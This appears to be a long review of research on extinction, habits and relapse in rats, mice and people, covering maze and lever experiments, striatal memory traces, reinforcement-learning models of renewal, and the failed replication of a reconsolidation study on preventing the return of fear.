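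The groups were small, and a modest effect could easily be missed with six rats. But ordinary extinction had a very large effect in a group of the same size, while the latent groups hardly differed from the controls. A harder problem is that the turning rats had found food in two places and the others in one. Goodman and Packard accept that this difference may have contributed to the result. They also did not separately measure whether the turning rats had learned that the arms were empty. The rats may have known this and turned left anyway, or they may never have paid much attention to where the food was, since the task did not require it.

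Goodman, Gabriele and Packard (2016), in *Hippocampus NMDA receptors selectively mediate latent extinction of place learning*, found the same pattern in a water maze, where rats swam to a hidden platform instead of running for food. This rules out an explanation specific to food, but the work came from the same laboratory. Studies by other researchers from the 1940s to the 1960s give indirect support, since latent extinction worked in rooms with varied surroundings, where rats tend to learn places, and failed in uniform surroundings, where they tend to learn movements. No other laboratory seems to have repeated the plus-maze comparison itself, and all of this evidence is from rats.

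### Two kinds of extinction in the brain

The hippocampus helps a rat learn where things are, and the dorsolateral striatum (the upper outer part of the striatum) helps it link a situation to a movement. Packard's laboratory tested whether extinction involves the same two regions.

In *Multiple memory systems and extinction*, a thesis from that laboratory, rats first learned to run down a straight alley for food. Some then received a local anaesthetic in the hippocampus before each extinction session. These rats stopped running normally if they could run to the empty goal, but not if they were confined there, a procedure called latent extinction. In *Differential effects of neural inactivation of the dorsolateral striatum on response and latent extinction*, Goodman, Gabriele and Packard (2017) found the reverse. Anaesthetic in the dorsolateral striatum impaired ordinary extinction but left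 latent extinction intact.

These results suggest that a rat can learn "no food here" and "don't run" separately. But they come from the alley, where no one can tell what the rat originally learned. Later experiments in the plus-maze make the separation less clear. According to Goodman and Packard's review, inactivating the dorsolateral striatum after an extinction session impaired the extinction of a learned turn but seemed to help the extinction of a learned place. The brain region involved in extinction therefore depends on what the rat first learned as well as on the extinction method.

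Goodman and Packard suggest that smokers' knowledge that smoking is dangerous, which they generally have, may do as little to weaken their habit as being placed in an empty arm does to weaken a rat's habit of turning left. This is a conjecture, but one result from their laboratory is relevant. Latent extinction worked less well when the original reward was cocaine instead of sugar, while ordinary extinction worked equally well with both.

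### The outcome-devaluation test

So far, the evidence that the left turn is a habit has come from the task and the brain region involved. The standard behavioural test is outcome devaluation, which separates habits from goal-directed actions, which an animal performs because it expects a particular outcome and wants it. Experimenters train an animal to work for a food, then make the food unattractive away from the task, by letting the animal eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. They then let the animal work again but give it no food. If it could earn the unwanted food during the test, it could learn from the result, which might weaken even a habit. Without that feedback, a drop in responding must come from what the animal already knows about the outcome and its present worth.

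Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, used the test on mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. The lever delivered the drink at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds. Some mice trained on this schedule for two days and others for seven. Each mouse then took a ten-minute test on separate days, once after free access to the flavour it had worked for and once after free access to the other flavour, which controlled for being full. The mice with two days' training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, but those with seven days' training pressed about equally after either.

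The researchers then repeated the test with a drug that silenced the dorsolateral striatum in specially prepared mice. This time, mice with seven days' training again pressed less for the flavour they had just drunk. They must still have known what the lever produced and how much they wanted it, although this knowledge had stopped affecting their behaviour before the drug was given. A trainer who measured only the value estimate in these mice would have found it correct and might have expected the pressing to stop.

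Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze*, ran the test in a maze. They trained rats from one starting arm with food always in the same place, so a rat could learn either the place or the turn. Then they started each rat from the opposite arm. A rat that had learned the place would go back to it, while a rat that had learned the turn would repeat it and end up on the other side.

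When 24 rats had just eaten ordinary chow, 14 went to the place and 10 made the old turn. When the same rats had eaten their fill of the chocolate pellets used in training, which made the pellets less attractive, all 24 still ran, but only 6 went to the place and 18 made the turn. Kosaki and colleagues conclude that, of the two strategies, only the place strategy depends on the food's current value.

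Kosaki and colleagues think it unlikely that the rats were simply avoiding a place that offered unwanted food, partly because the rats ran no more slowly when full of pellets. In a second experiment, 12 rats with damage to the hippocampus mostly made the turn whatever they had eaten. Ten undamaged rats, in a room with clearer landmarks, mostly went to the place, but they took longer to get there after eating the pellets. Each rat made only one test run after each kind of food, so these results rest on few choices, but they come from a different laboratory than Packard's and agree with his findings.

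However, De Leonibus, Costantini and colleagues (2011) found in *Cognitive and neural determinants of response strategy in the dual-solution plus-maze task* that a mouse's turn can be goal-directed or habitual, depending on the amount of training. Kosaki and colleagues object that these mice encountered the food in the maze while it was being devalued, which may have punished the turn directly. Goodman and Packard did not devalue the cereal, so it is uncertain whether 102 trials had made their rats' left turn a habit in the strict sense.

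### What a habit stores

Even a clear result on the devaluation test does not show what a habit consists of. It may consist of cached values, each a single stored number for how much reward an action has brought in a given situation. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* calls this the "model-free" account, because the learner chooses by these numbers without a model of what each action leads to. The number for turning left does not record that the reward was chocolate, so eating a bowl of chocolate does not change it. A habit made of cached values would therefore persist after devaluation, as would a habit without values.

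Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, propose that repetition alone strengthens a habit. A separate, goal-directed system chooses rewarding actions at first, and the habit system then copies whatever the animal does often. In simple form, the two accounts update different numbers after a left turn:

Cached value: Q ← Q + a × (r − Q)

Habit strength: H ← H + a × (1 − H)

Here r is the reward and a is the learning rate. If Q and H both start at 1 and a is 0.1, then after 30 unrewarded left turns Q has fallen to 0.04 and H is still 1. H falls only when the rat does something else in the same situation.

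Several recent findings suggest that repetition has an effect of its own. Greenstreet and colleagues found a dopamine signal in mice that tracks movement, which is the sort of teaching signal a value-free habit would need. However, they found it in the tail of the striatum, not in the part that Packard's laboratory inactivated. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* reports that the number of times people had made a choice affected their later choices regardless of reward. This effect was smaller than that of reward, so repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

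In related work in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Anne Collins (2025) reanalysed seven sets of human data on learning from reward. A combination of fast working memory and a slower, habit-like process explained people's choices better than standard value learning did. Psychologists had often taken the slow part of such learning as a sign of cached values, so this result removes some of the evidence for them. But people in these tasks were learning new responses, so the result doesn't show whether a well-practised habit contains a value.

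Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, support a position between the two. They tracked the movements of mice learning that a sound predicted a drink. When they manipulated dopamine, it had effects that a value-learning model did not predict. A model that learned a policy directly, with dopamine setting how much it learned each time, predicted them better. Reward still affects what such a model learns, but its policy need not contain a value.

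The strongest objection in this literature to the idea that habits ignore value comes from sequences of actions. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes rats that learned two sequences, each for a different food. The individual responses seemed habitual, since devaluing a food did not affect them. Yet the rats performed the whole sequence less often when it led to the devalued food. On this evidence, a goal-directed choice can start a series of movements that each look habitual, and an experimenter who counts only single movements would miss the effect of the food's value.

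### What should happen when only the value changes

All these accounts predict that a rat that heads for a place because it expects food there will change its behaviour on the next run once confinement has taught it that the place is empty. Goodman and Packard's rats did this. The accounts differ about rats that turn left out of habit.

If repetition alone strengthens the turn, confinement should not change it, and each unrewarded turn afterwards should keep it strong. This fits the failure of latent extinction, but makes it hard to explain why ordinary extinction worked. Both procedures teach the rat that the arms are empty, but only running to them reduced the turning. A value-free account therefore needs something more, such as Goodman and Packard's proposal that the rat learns to hold back the turn.

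A cached value explains both results more easily. The cached value of turning falls when the rat turns and finds nothing, but stays the same while the rat sits in the arm. A policy that learns from prediction errors behaves in much the same way. In either case, confinement may still have a delayed effect, because a rat that already knows the arm is empty should be disappointed as soon as it makes the turn.

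The author calculated the size of that effect using the actor-critic rules from the lever-pressing example. Suppose that after training the choice point and the arm both have a value of 1, the preference for the left turn exceeds that for the alternative by 3, and the learning rates are again 0.25 for the critic and 0.05 for the policy. Confinement then lowers the arm's value to 0. On the first test run, the rat moves from a place worth 1 to a place worth 0, so the error is −1 and the preference for the left turn falls by 0.05. A rat that wasn't confined has no error as it turns, because its value for the arm is still 1. When it finds the dish empty, the arm's value falls, which affects the turn only on later runs.

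After four unrewarded runs, the preference for turning left has fallen by 0.14 in the confined rat and 0.05 in the other, and both still turn left about 95% of the time. If the two learning rates are swapped, so that the policy learns faster than the critic, the confined rat turns left 89% of the time after four runs and the other still turns left 95% of the time. An experiment with six rats per group and four test runs could not reliably detect even that difference.

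A longer series of unrewarded runs could show whether correcting a value speeds up the later unlearning of a habit. If value estimates train the habit, rats that have been confined in the empty arms should stop turning sooner than rats that have not, even though both groups turn equally often at first. If the habit depends only on repetition, the confinement should not affect how soon they stop. No one seems to have published this comparison for a turning habit.

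## Lever pressing that returns after extinction

Extinction can stop a rat from turning left or pressing a lever, but the rat may still be able to do either without relearning it. In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) trained rats to press a lever for food in one box, then withdrew the food in a second box, where the pressing died away. The rats pressed again when they were returned to the first box.

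The rats might have pressed again because they expected food and wanted it, or merely out of habit.

### Actions and habits in a new box

Steinfeld and Bouton (2020), in *Context and renewal of habits and goal-directed actions after extinction*, used the outcome-devaluation test to find out whether lever pressing that returns after extinction is a habit or a goal-directed action. Steinfeld's 2019 thesis from the same laboratory, *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*, describes two experiments of this design in detail.

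In the first experiment, 32 rats had three training sessions in box A, where pressing a lever delivered a pellet at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds. Each session ended after 30 pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever for twelve days, during which half the rats had nausea-inducing injections on the days they ate pellets and soon refused the pellets. The other rats had the injections and the pellets on different days and kept their appetite for them. All the rats then had three days of extinction in box B, which had a different smell and floor. Finally, each rat had ten minutes with the lever in each box, without food.

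All the rats pressed more in box A than in box B. In box A, the rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than the others. The pressing that returned was therefore still goal-directed, as it had been before extinction, because it depended on what the pellets were worth.

The second experiment gave 16 rats twelve training sessions, enough to produce a habit in that laboratory, and then four days of extinction. Pressing again returned in box A, but this time the rats with the aversion pressed about as much as the others. When later offered pellets, these rats refused nearly all of them. The pressing had returned as a habit, although with eight rats in each group a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

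On the first day of extinction in box B, the heavily trained rats with the aversion pressed less than the others, as if their pressing had become goal-directed again. Steinfeld suggests that the move to a new box had weakened the habit. But the difference disappeared over the next two days, though the rats were still in box B, and Steinfeld admits that this is hard to explain.

Steinfeld and Bouton also trained rats in box A, extinguished the pressing in box B and tested it in a third box, C. Pressing returned there too, so leaving the extinction box was enough to bring it back. This time it was goal-directed even in the rats that had learned it as a habit, so the habit itself seemed tied to the box where they had formed it.

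Habit training may therefore suppress goal-directed learning much as extinction suppresses a response. Steinfeld tested this in a thesis by giving rats three training sessions in box A and then twelve in box B, with no extinction. An aversion to the pellets reduced pressing in box A but made no significant difference in box B. This is weak evidence by itself, because the difference between the boxes was not statistically significant in the 15 rats analysed.

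*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a result that supports the same idea without a change of box. Rats with a lever-pressing habit received an unfamiliar food for half an hour just before the test, and their pressing became sensitive to the pellets' devaluation again. Bouton proposes that an animal keeps both kinds of learning, and that the habit suppresses the goal-directed action only in the situation that triggers the habit.

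### Learning to withhold a response

If extinction suppresses pressing in one box but not in another, the rat must have learned something about the box. The simplest possibility is that the box becomes a sign that no food is coming, but an experiment by Todd and colleagues (2014), described in Steinfeld's thesis, suggests that the rat learns something more specific.

In one experiment, rats learned two responses that earned food only while certain signals were on. The researchers extinguished the first response in one box and the second in another, then used different signals to prompt both responses in each box. In each box, the response extinguished there came back less strongly than the other. If the rats had simply learned that a box meant no food, both responses should have weakened equally. They seem to have learned to withhold a particular response in a particular place, which is one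 of the explanations that the simple actor-critic model leaves out.

### Two triggers at once

Someone who replaced smoking with evenings at a running club might return from a long trip to find that the club has closed. Smoking could then return through spontaneous recovery, because time has passed, and through resurgence, because the alternative is no longer available. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues tested whether the two effects are additive.

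Eighty students played a computer game in which clicking a key shot down planes. For the first 12 planes there was only one key. For the next 24, that key did nothing and a second key worked instead, so the students mostly switched to it. They then had four test trials of four seconds each. Half took the test immediately and half 48 hours later. Within each half, the second key still worked for 20 students and had stopped working for the other 20.

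Averaged over the four trials, the students clicked the old key more after a two-day wait, and also more when the new key stopped working. Those who had both changes clicked it most, at 19.7 clicks a minute. The rates of the two groups with only one change added up to 21.6, which was not significantly different from 19.7, so Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues conclude that the effects are additive.

The evidence that two triggers produce more clicking on the old key than one is stronger than the evidence that their effects add exactly. The researchers first compared the groups on the opening test trial alone, where only the students with both changes clicked the old key significantly more than those with neither. They switched to the four-trial average because students need time to discover that the new key has stopped working. Adding the rates for each change alone also double-counts any clicking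 that would have happened without either change, so the comparison could miss an effect larger than the sum. Ritchey and colleagues did find an effect larger than the sum in earlier experiments, when people returned to the original context and lost the alternative reward at the same time.

### Separate cells for learning and extinction

If the old response survives extinction, something in the brain must preserve it. In *Dual Engram Architecture within a Single Striatal Cell Type*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a stored trace of it in the dorsomedial striatum, the upper inner part of the striatum. They trained mice for about eight weeks to press a lever for alcohol, with a light and a tone at each delivery. For the next nine days, pressing produced no alcohol, light or tone.

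The mice were genetically modified so that an injection would permanently label neurons active around the time it was given. Some mice were injected during training and others on the second day of extinction. The researchers focused on one type of cell, which generally promotes movement, and found similar numbers of labelled cells in both groups.

When the light and tone returned, the mice pressed the lever again. Cells labelled during training were more likely to be active in this test than in a further extinction session. They were also more likely to be active in the test than cells labelled during extinction. Mice pressed more when more of their training cells became active.

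To test whether the cells affected behaviour, the researchers used a drug that silenced or activated only the labelled ones:

- Silencing the training cells reduced the pressing that followed the return of the light and tone. It did not change pressing in an ordinary extinction session, and did not stop the mice from resuming a different response that they had learned for sucrose.
- Activating the extinction cells, three weeks after extinction, reduced pressing both in an extinction session and when the light and tone returned. This shows that the cells can suppress pressing, though not that extinction normally depends on them.

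The extinction cells were more often in striosomes, small patches of the striatum that inhibit dopamine neurons, and they had a stronger effect on those neurons than the training cells did. Mice learned to press a lever when pressing it triggered light that stimulated the training cells, but not when the light stimulated the extinction cells.

Xie and colleagues trace the old memory to connections from the cortex to the striatum that strengthened during learning and stayed strong. Artificially strengthening such connections was enough to trigger relapse-like pressing. This is unusually direct evidence of where old learning survives, but it doesn't show whether that learning is a value estimate or a policy. The mice worked to have the training cells stimulated, as if the cells' activity was rewarding, which would fit a value estimate, but cells of this type also promote movement, so they could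 instead store a policy.

*Acquisition‐Recruited and MOR‐Expressing Striatal dMSNs Differentially Regulate Extinction and Cue‐Induced Relapse* (Xie, Wang and Wang, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, is mostly about how extinction affects the training cells. When the light and tone returned, mice that had been through extinction pressed at 44% of their training level, compared with 117% for mice that had spent the same days in the box without a lever. Extinction also reduced the share of training cells that became active during the test.

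The cell counts came from only three mice in each group, and extinction had reduced overall activity in this part of the striatum. Training cells made up about the same proportion of the active cells of their type whether or not a mouse had been through extinction. The old memory may have been harder to reactivate, but the counts don't show that extinction affected it specifically.

A further experiment gives better evidence that activity in these cells weakens extinction. The researchers used a drug to keep the training cells active during extinction sessions, and pressing declined more slowly. When they later tested the mice without the drug, the treated mice pressed at 99% of their training level, compared with 52% for the controls.

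### An old habit beneath a new one

An old habit can also survive beneath a newer one. Smith, Virkud and colleagues (2012) studied this in rats running a T-shaped maze, in *Reversible online control of habitual behavior by optogenetic perturbation of medial prefrontal cortex*. Trafton describes the task in *How the brain controls our habits*, a news article from the researchers' university. A tone signaled which way to turn, and a correct turn earned chocolate milk on the left or sugar water on the right. After long training, the researchers made the chocolate milk nauseating. The rats stopped drinking it but still ran left on cue, so the run was a habit in the strict sense.

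The researchers then used light to silence the infralimbic cortex, a small region at the front of the brain, for about three seconds during each run. The rats stopped their habitual run to the left within three runs on average. Their general ability to perform and motivation to consume rewards did not measurably change.

Over the following weeks, the rats formed a new habit of running right regardless of the tone. When the researchers silenced the same region again, the rats dropped the new habit and went back to running left on cue within two runs on average. They had not relearned the old habit, and they still disliked its reward.

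The infralimbic cortex seems to select which habit the rat performs, and to favour the newest. It can't simply be where habits are stored, because the old habit came back while that region was silent. In Trafton's article, Ann Graybiel, the senior researcher, argues that the old habit must still be "totally intact". Its quick return shows that enough of it survived to produce the behaviour, but a somewhat weakened habit could return just as quickly.

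A firing pattern in the dorsolateral striatum can also fade and return. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes neurons there that came to fire most at the beginning and end of each run as rats mastered a maze. The pattern faded when the researchers removed or greatly reduced the rewards, and returned almost fully when they restored them. Smith and Graybiel leave open whether the brain had suppressed the pattern, moved it to another region, or kept it at a level too faint for their electrodes to detect.

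### Why unlearning alone cannot explain a return

A learner that stores only a single value estimate for the lever cannot resume pressing in these ways, because extinction returns it to its untrained state. The two-rate model of reaching avoids this problem, but it does not include context.

The simple actor-critic learner keeps its preference for the lever but never stops pressing. An adequate model has to stop pressing during extinction while keeping enough of the old learning to start pressing again.

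### Repair 1: creating a new situation

Redish, Jensen and colleagues (2007) proposed one solution in *Reconciling Reinforcement Learning Models With Behavioral Extinction and Renewal*. Their model adds a process that recognises situations to the usual process that learns values. In outline:

1. The learner compares the cues around it with the situations it has stored, and picks the best match.
2. It looks up the value of each action in that situation and chooses an action.
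3. It uses the prediction error to update the value of that action in that situation.
4. If expected rewards keep failing to arrive, it creates a new situation, which has its own values.

Suppose, for illustration, that pressing has a value of 1 in the old situation, the learning rate is 0.1, and the learner creates a new situation after five unrewarded presses. By then the old value has fallen to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Later unrewarded presses affect only the new situation, so the old value stays at 0.59 however long extinction lasts. When the rat returns to the first box, the cues match the old situation again and pressing resumes.

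The idea resembles Heald and colleagues' model of reaching, which has separate memories. Later latent-cause models developed this idea further. Redish and colleagues also apply it to gambling. Someone who treats a losing streak as a different situation from a winning one can keep losing without lowering the value they place on betting when they feel lucky.

### Repair 2: a context that inhibits

The second solution keeps the Rescorla-Wagner model but counts the surroundings as a cue. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) develops this solution for fear of a signal that predicts a shock. Here the lever replaces the signal and food replaces the shock.

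Each cue has a weight w. The model adds up the weights of the cues that are present, treats any negative total as zero, and then updates each of those cues:

prediction = max(w_lever + w_box, 0)

w ← w + λ × (reward − prediction)

A calculation made for this report shows how renewal follows. Suppose training in box A leaves the lever with a weight of 0.8 and the box with 0.2, any new box starts at 0, and the learning rate λ is 0.1. On the first unrewarded trial in box B, the prediction is 0.8, so the error is −0.8. The lever's weight falls to 0.72 and box B's to −0.08. On the second trial, the prediction is 0.64, and the weights fall to 0.656 and −0.144.

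Learning stops when the two weights cancel, with the lever at 0.4 and box B at −0.4. Box B now inhibits pressing, and this inhibition protects what is left of the lever's weight, because a prediction of zero produces no further error. Leaving out the time that the rat spends in a box without the lever, the model gives these results:

| Training box | Extinction box | Test box | Lever's weight | Test box's weight | Prediction at test |
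|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| A | B | A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A | B | C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A | A | B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Reinstatement follows from the same rule. A free pellet in box B, with the lever absent, raises the box's weight by 0.1, because the model predicts no reward and the actual reward is 1. Four free pellets bring the weight from −0.4 back to 0, so the model predicts 0.4 when the lever next appears.

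Spontaneous recovery needs one more assumption, which is that negative weights slowly decay while positive ones last:

if w < 0, w ← w − ρ × w

If the decay rate ρ is 0.01, box B's weight shrinks from −0.4 to about −0.15 over 100 time steps away from the lever. The prediction there rises from 0 to 0.25 without any further training. Paskewitz and colleagues derive from this rule the new prediction that spontaneous recovery should depend on context. Box C, for example, has no inhibition that could decay, so waiting should not increase pressing there any further.

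A single weight for each box cannot explain the experiment by Todd and colleagues, since it would suppress every response in that box equally. Fear experiments pose the same problem when researchers extinguish two signals in two places. Paskewitz and colleagues handle it by adding weights for combinations, such as a particular signal in a particular place. They set the model's parameters by hand and aimed to reproduce only which group shows more fear, so the exact sizes of the simulated effects mean little.

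Both repairs explain how a prediction of reward can return, so they fit the return of a goal-directed action. A returning habit is harder for them to explain, because Steinfeld's heavily trained rats resumed pressing for pellets they would no longer eat. Their pressing could still have depended on a cached value that the aversion had not changed, or the change of box might have reactivated a stored policy. Neither repair explains why the same habit became goal-directed in box C.

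### Suppression and erasure together

Both repairs also imply that extinction erases some of the old learning. In the example of the first repair, the old value drops from 1 to 0.59 before the learner creates a new situation. In the second, the lever loses half its weight and inhibition from the box cancels the other half. If the inhibition decays, a long extinction erases more, because each small loss of inhibition makes the prediction positive again and the resulting errors further reduce the lever's weight. With the numbers above, another 100 unrewarded trials would lower that weight from 0.40 to about 0.25.

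Some evidence that extinction partly erases the original learning comes from varying where extinction takes place. When a fear is trained and extinguished in the same place and then tested in a new one, it returns only weakly and sometimes not at all, according to Paskewitz and colleagues. It returns more strongly if extinction happened away from the training place and the test is again in a new place. In the model, the difference comes from extra unlearning, because the training context already predicts the shock and so makes the early errors larger. Another possible explanation is that what the animal learns in extinction transfers better to new places when extinction happens in the training place.

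The alcohol experiments are just as hard to interpret. Extinction more than halved the mice's relapse, but it could have done so by weakening the old learning or by suppressing it. Researchers tested the mice for relapse in the same kind of box they had used for extinction, where suppression should be strongest. To estimate how much of the old learning was erased, they would have to test the mice in a different kind of box and compare them there with mice that had never been through extinction.

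## Reconsolidation: attempts to rewrite the old memory itself

To remove old learning rather than suppress it, a trainer has to change the original memory. Some researchers think reconsolidation makes this possible. According to their theory, a reminder makes a stable memory unstable, particularly if something about the reminder is surprising. The brain then takes a few hours to store the memory again, and during that time a drug could weaken it or new experience could alter it.

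The idea goes back to a 1968 experiment in which an electric shock to the brain made animals lose a day-old fear, but only if they had just encountered again the signal they feared.

### A drug after recall

Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, revived interest in the subject. They trained rats to fear a signal and reminded them of it 1 or 14 days later. Shortly after the reminder, they infused anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins, into the amygdala, a region important for learning fear. On later tests, the rats behaved as if they had forgotten the fear after either delay. The drug had no such effect without a reminder or when infused six hours after one, so it hadn't simply damaged the amygdala.

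The number of reminders seems to determine which memory a drug affects. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes an experiment on medaka fish that had learned a fear. When the fish were given a similar drug after one reminder, they lost the fear. When they were given it after several reminders, they lost what they had learned in extinction instead, and the fear returned the next day.

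Memories that seem lost after this kind of treatment can return. In one experiment, rats responded less a day after the treatment, but their responding had recovered by the sixth day. In another, a drug given right after training seemed to prevent a memory from forming, yet the memory reappeared when the rats received the drug again before the test. The drugged state may have acted as a context, like the boxes in experiments on renewal.

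The published record may also be too favourable. Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues (2020), in *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories*, report evidence of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. In a long series of attempts to repeat such experiments in rats, researchers found no forgetting, although they checked that their drugs worked in other ways. But they injected the drugs into the body, so the failures don't directly contradict the results of infusing anisomycin into the amygdala.

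### A reminder before extinction

Monfils and colleagues (2009) tried to update a memory without drugs. They taught rats to fear a tone, played it once without a shock the next day, and began extinction 10 minutes or an hour later. The fear did not return after a month, after unexpected shocks or in a new context, but it did return in rats that had extinction outside the supposed six-hour window.

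This result is puzzling because the reminder is the same as the first trial of any extinction session. The main difference from ordinary extinction is the long gap before the second trial.

Schiller, Monfils and colleagues reported the same effect in people in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* (2010). Volunteers saw blue and yellow squares, and one colour came with a mild shock to the wrist 37.5% of the time. The next day, one group saw a square of that colour once as a reminder and began extinction 10 minutes later. A second group began extinction six hours after the reminder, and a third had extinction without a reminder. On the third day, the researchers measured fear by how much people's skin sweated in response to the squares. Fear returned in the second and third groups but not in the first, and in a smaller sample the difference was still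 there a year later.

The successful treatment removed the first group's automatic response, but according to a news report by the British Psychological Society (BPS), all the participants still remembered that the square had come with a shock.

### The registered replication

Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, repeated the experiment with the two groups that mattered most, those with and without a reminder 10 minutes before extinction. Before they collected any data, a journal reviewed their plan and agreed to publish the result. Their final sample of 124 people, compared with 42 in the same two groups originally, gave them a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the average in earlier human studies.

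They measured fear as the difference between responses to the two squares, on a scale where a person's average response to the shock is 1. At the end of extinction the difference was 0.01 in both groups. On the third day, a day later, it was 0.22 in people who had had the reminder and 0.17 in people who hadn't. Four unexpected shocks then revived the fear about equally in both groups. The reminder made no significant difference to either kind of return, and the small difference on the third day was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

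The replication attempt also uncovered a problem with the original study. *The three R's of scientific integrity* (McIntosh and Chambers, 2020) recounts that about three-quarters of the first 35 volunteers failed the published criteria for having learned and then extinguished the fear, whereas the original paper had reported excluding only 8%. The original researchers then acknowledged that they had excluded about half of the people they enrolled, based on judgements they made after seeing the first or second day's data. They supplied new criteria that matched 93% of those decisions. Even with these criteria, Chalkia and colleagues had to recruit 246 people to reach their target.

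Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) then reanalysed the original data with the exclusion criteria from the first paper, with those from its later correction, with no exclusions, and with the exclusions the original researchers had actually made. Only the last analysis gave a pattern resembling the published one, and even then the difference in reinstatement was not significant. McIntosh and Chambers conclude that the 2010 study should no longer count as evidence for the effect, though they add that this does not bear on other studies.

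### What the other studies add up to

Before the replication, Kredlow, Unger and Otto (2016) did a meta-analysis of the available studies. As Chalkia and colleagues summarise it, a reminder before extinction had no significant benefit for fear in animals and a small-to-moderate one in people. For memories of reward, which are closer to the lever pressing discussed earlier, the effect was large in animals, while the few human studies had conflicting results.

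The finding on human fear was fragile. Only three of the studies tested whether fear returned with time, and only the 2010 experiment among them reported that the reminder prevented this. Smaller studies also tended to find larger effects, a common sign of publication bias, although a statistical check for that bias indicated that no correction was needed.

*A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* finds that only a minority of later studies have reproduced the benefit. *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size and skin conductance* is an informative failure because it first analysed the data without excluding anyone. It found no difference between reminded and unreminded signals, either in that analysis or after applying the corrected exclusion criteria from the 2010 study. Positive reports continue to appear. *Dissociable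 memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* reports long-term loss of fear in people after a reminder and extinction, and its researchers added an acknowledgement of the failed replications during peer review.

### Did the reminder make the memory unstable?

Defenders of the procedure reply that it can work only if the reminder destabilises the memory, as *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* argues. Old and strong memories seem to resist destabilisation. A reminder that isn't surprising may leave a memory stable, while one that is too surprising may start ordinary extinction.

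Some of these conditions are testable. *Using Extinction-Renewal to Circumvent the Memory Strength Boundary Condition in Fear Memory* reports that a sedative could disrupt a strong fear in rats once the fear had been extinguished and had then returned in a different box. But Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, could not reproduce their own laboratory's finding about surprise. They gave people a reminder with one prediction error, several or none, followed by the drug propranolol. The group with one error should have lost its fear. The researchers found no evidence that it had, but they caution that their data are hard to interpret.

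The defence is hard to test because researchers have no independent sign in people that a memory has become unstable. If the fear stays away, they infer that the reminder made the memory unstable, and if it returns, they can infer that the reminder didn't, so no result would count against the theory. Monfils and colleagues found a chemical change in the amygdala of rats after the reminder that may mark an unstable memory, but researchers can't check for it in human volunteers.

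Boundary conditions also explain a failure to find the effect better when a study changed the procedure than when it copied it. Chalkia and colleagues used the same squares, the same rate of shocks and the same 10-minute gap as the original study. Some unknown difference between the two studies' volunteers could still matter, but if the original procedure doesn't reliably produce the effect, there may be no effect for boundary conditions to limit.

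In some experiments, extinction worked better when the reminder came after it, which is hard to reconcile with the theory itself. A reminder can't make a memory modifiable during training that has already ended, so at least some of the benefit must have another cause.

### Can a habit be destabilised?

Researchers long doubted that instrumental responses, such as pressing a lever for food, reconsolidate, because blocking protein synthesis after recall did not disrupt them. Cahill, Vousden and colleagues (2018), in *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum Does Not Enduringly Disrupt*, point out that the early studies did not separate goal-directed actions from habits. Later work disrupted a well-learned instrumental response, but only under specific conditions, with a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many kinds of learning require.

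In theory, the recall session has to differ from training, because if a lever delivers the same reward as before, the rat has nothing to update. The theory doesn't specify how large the difference must be. Cahill and colleagues trained rats to find a sugar pellet in one arm of a T-shaped maze, then changed two things at once by giving each rat a single run from the opposite side with no pellet. This run showed whether the rat was relying on the pellet's location or the direction of the turn.

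Before this run, the researchers gave some of the rats an infusion into the rear of the dorsolateral striatum, the region linked to learned turns. The infusion was expected to reduce the activity of zif268, a gene that helps to restabilise other kinds of memory, by about 60%. It did not significantly change what the rats did on the run. When the researchers tested 43 rats three days later, the odds of making the old turn were 4.67 times higher in rats given an inactive version than in treated rats. After a week there was no difference. Another 30 rats, given their infusions six hours after the run, showed no effect at either test.

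The early difference is weak evidence that the treatment changed a habit. In a preliminary experiment, 8 of 12 untreated rats switched between making the turn and going to the place from one test to the next. After 21 days of training, 13 of 16 rats without implants went to the place, so extended training had not produced the dominant habit the researchers expected. If the infusion did weaken the old turn, the turn's return within a week looks more like temporary suppression than erasure.

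### Old cause or new cause

*The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman et al., 2017) presents a model of when new experience should rewrite a memory and when it should leave the memory alone. The learner assumes that latent (hidden) causes produce what it observes, and it keeps a separate prediction for each cause. When an expected shock doesn't occur, the learner lowers its old prediction if it attributes the trial to the old cause. If it infers a new cause, it forms a new memory and leaves the old one unchanged.

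For a single signal, the model gives each possible cause a score:

old cause: (sum of 1/time since each of its trials) × e^(−(r − w)²/2σ²)

new cause: α × e^(−r²/2σ²)

Here r is the strength of the shock, w is the shock that the old cause predicts, σ² is how much variation the learner expects, and α is its readiness to infer new causes. The first part of each score favours causes that have been active often and recently. The second favours causes that predicted the outcome well, and a new cause predicts no shock. Dividing the old cause's score by the total gives its probability, q, and the learner then updates the old memory in proportion:

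w ← w + η × q × (r − w)

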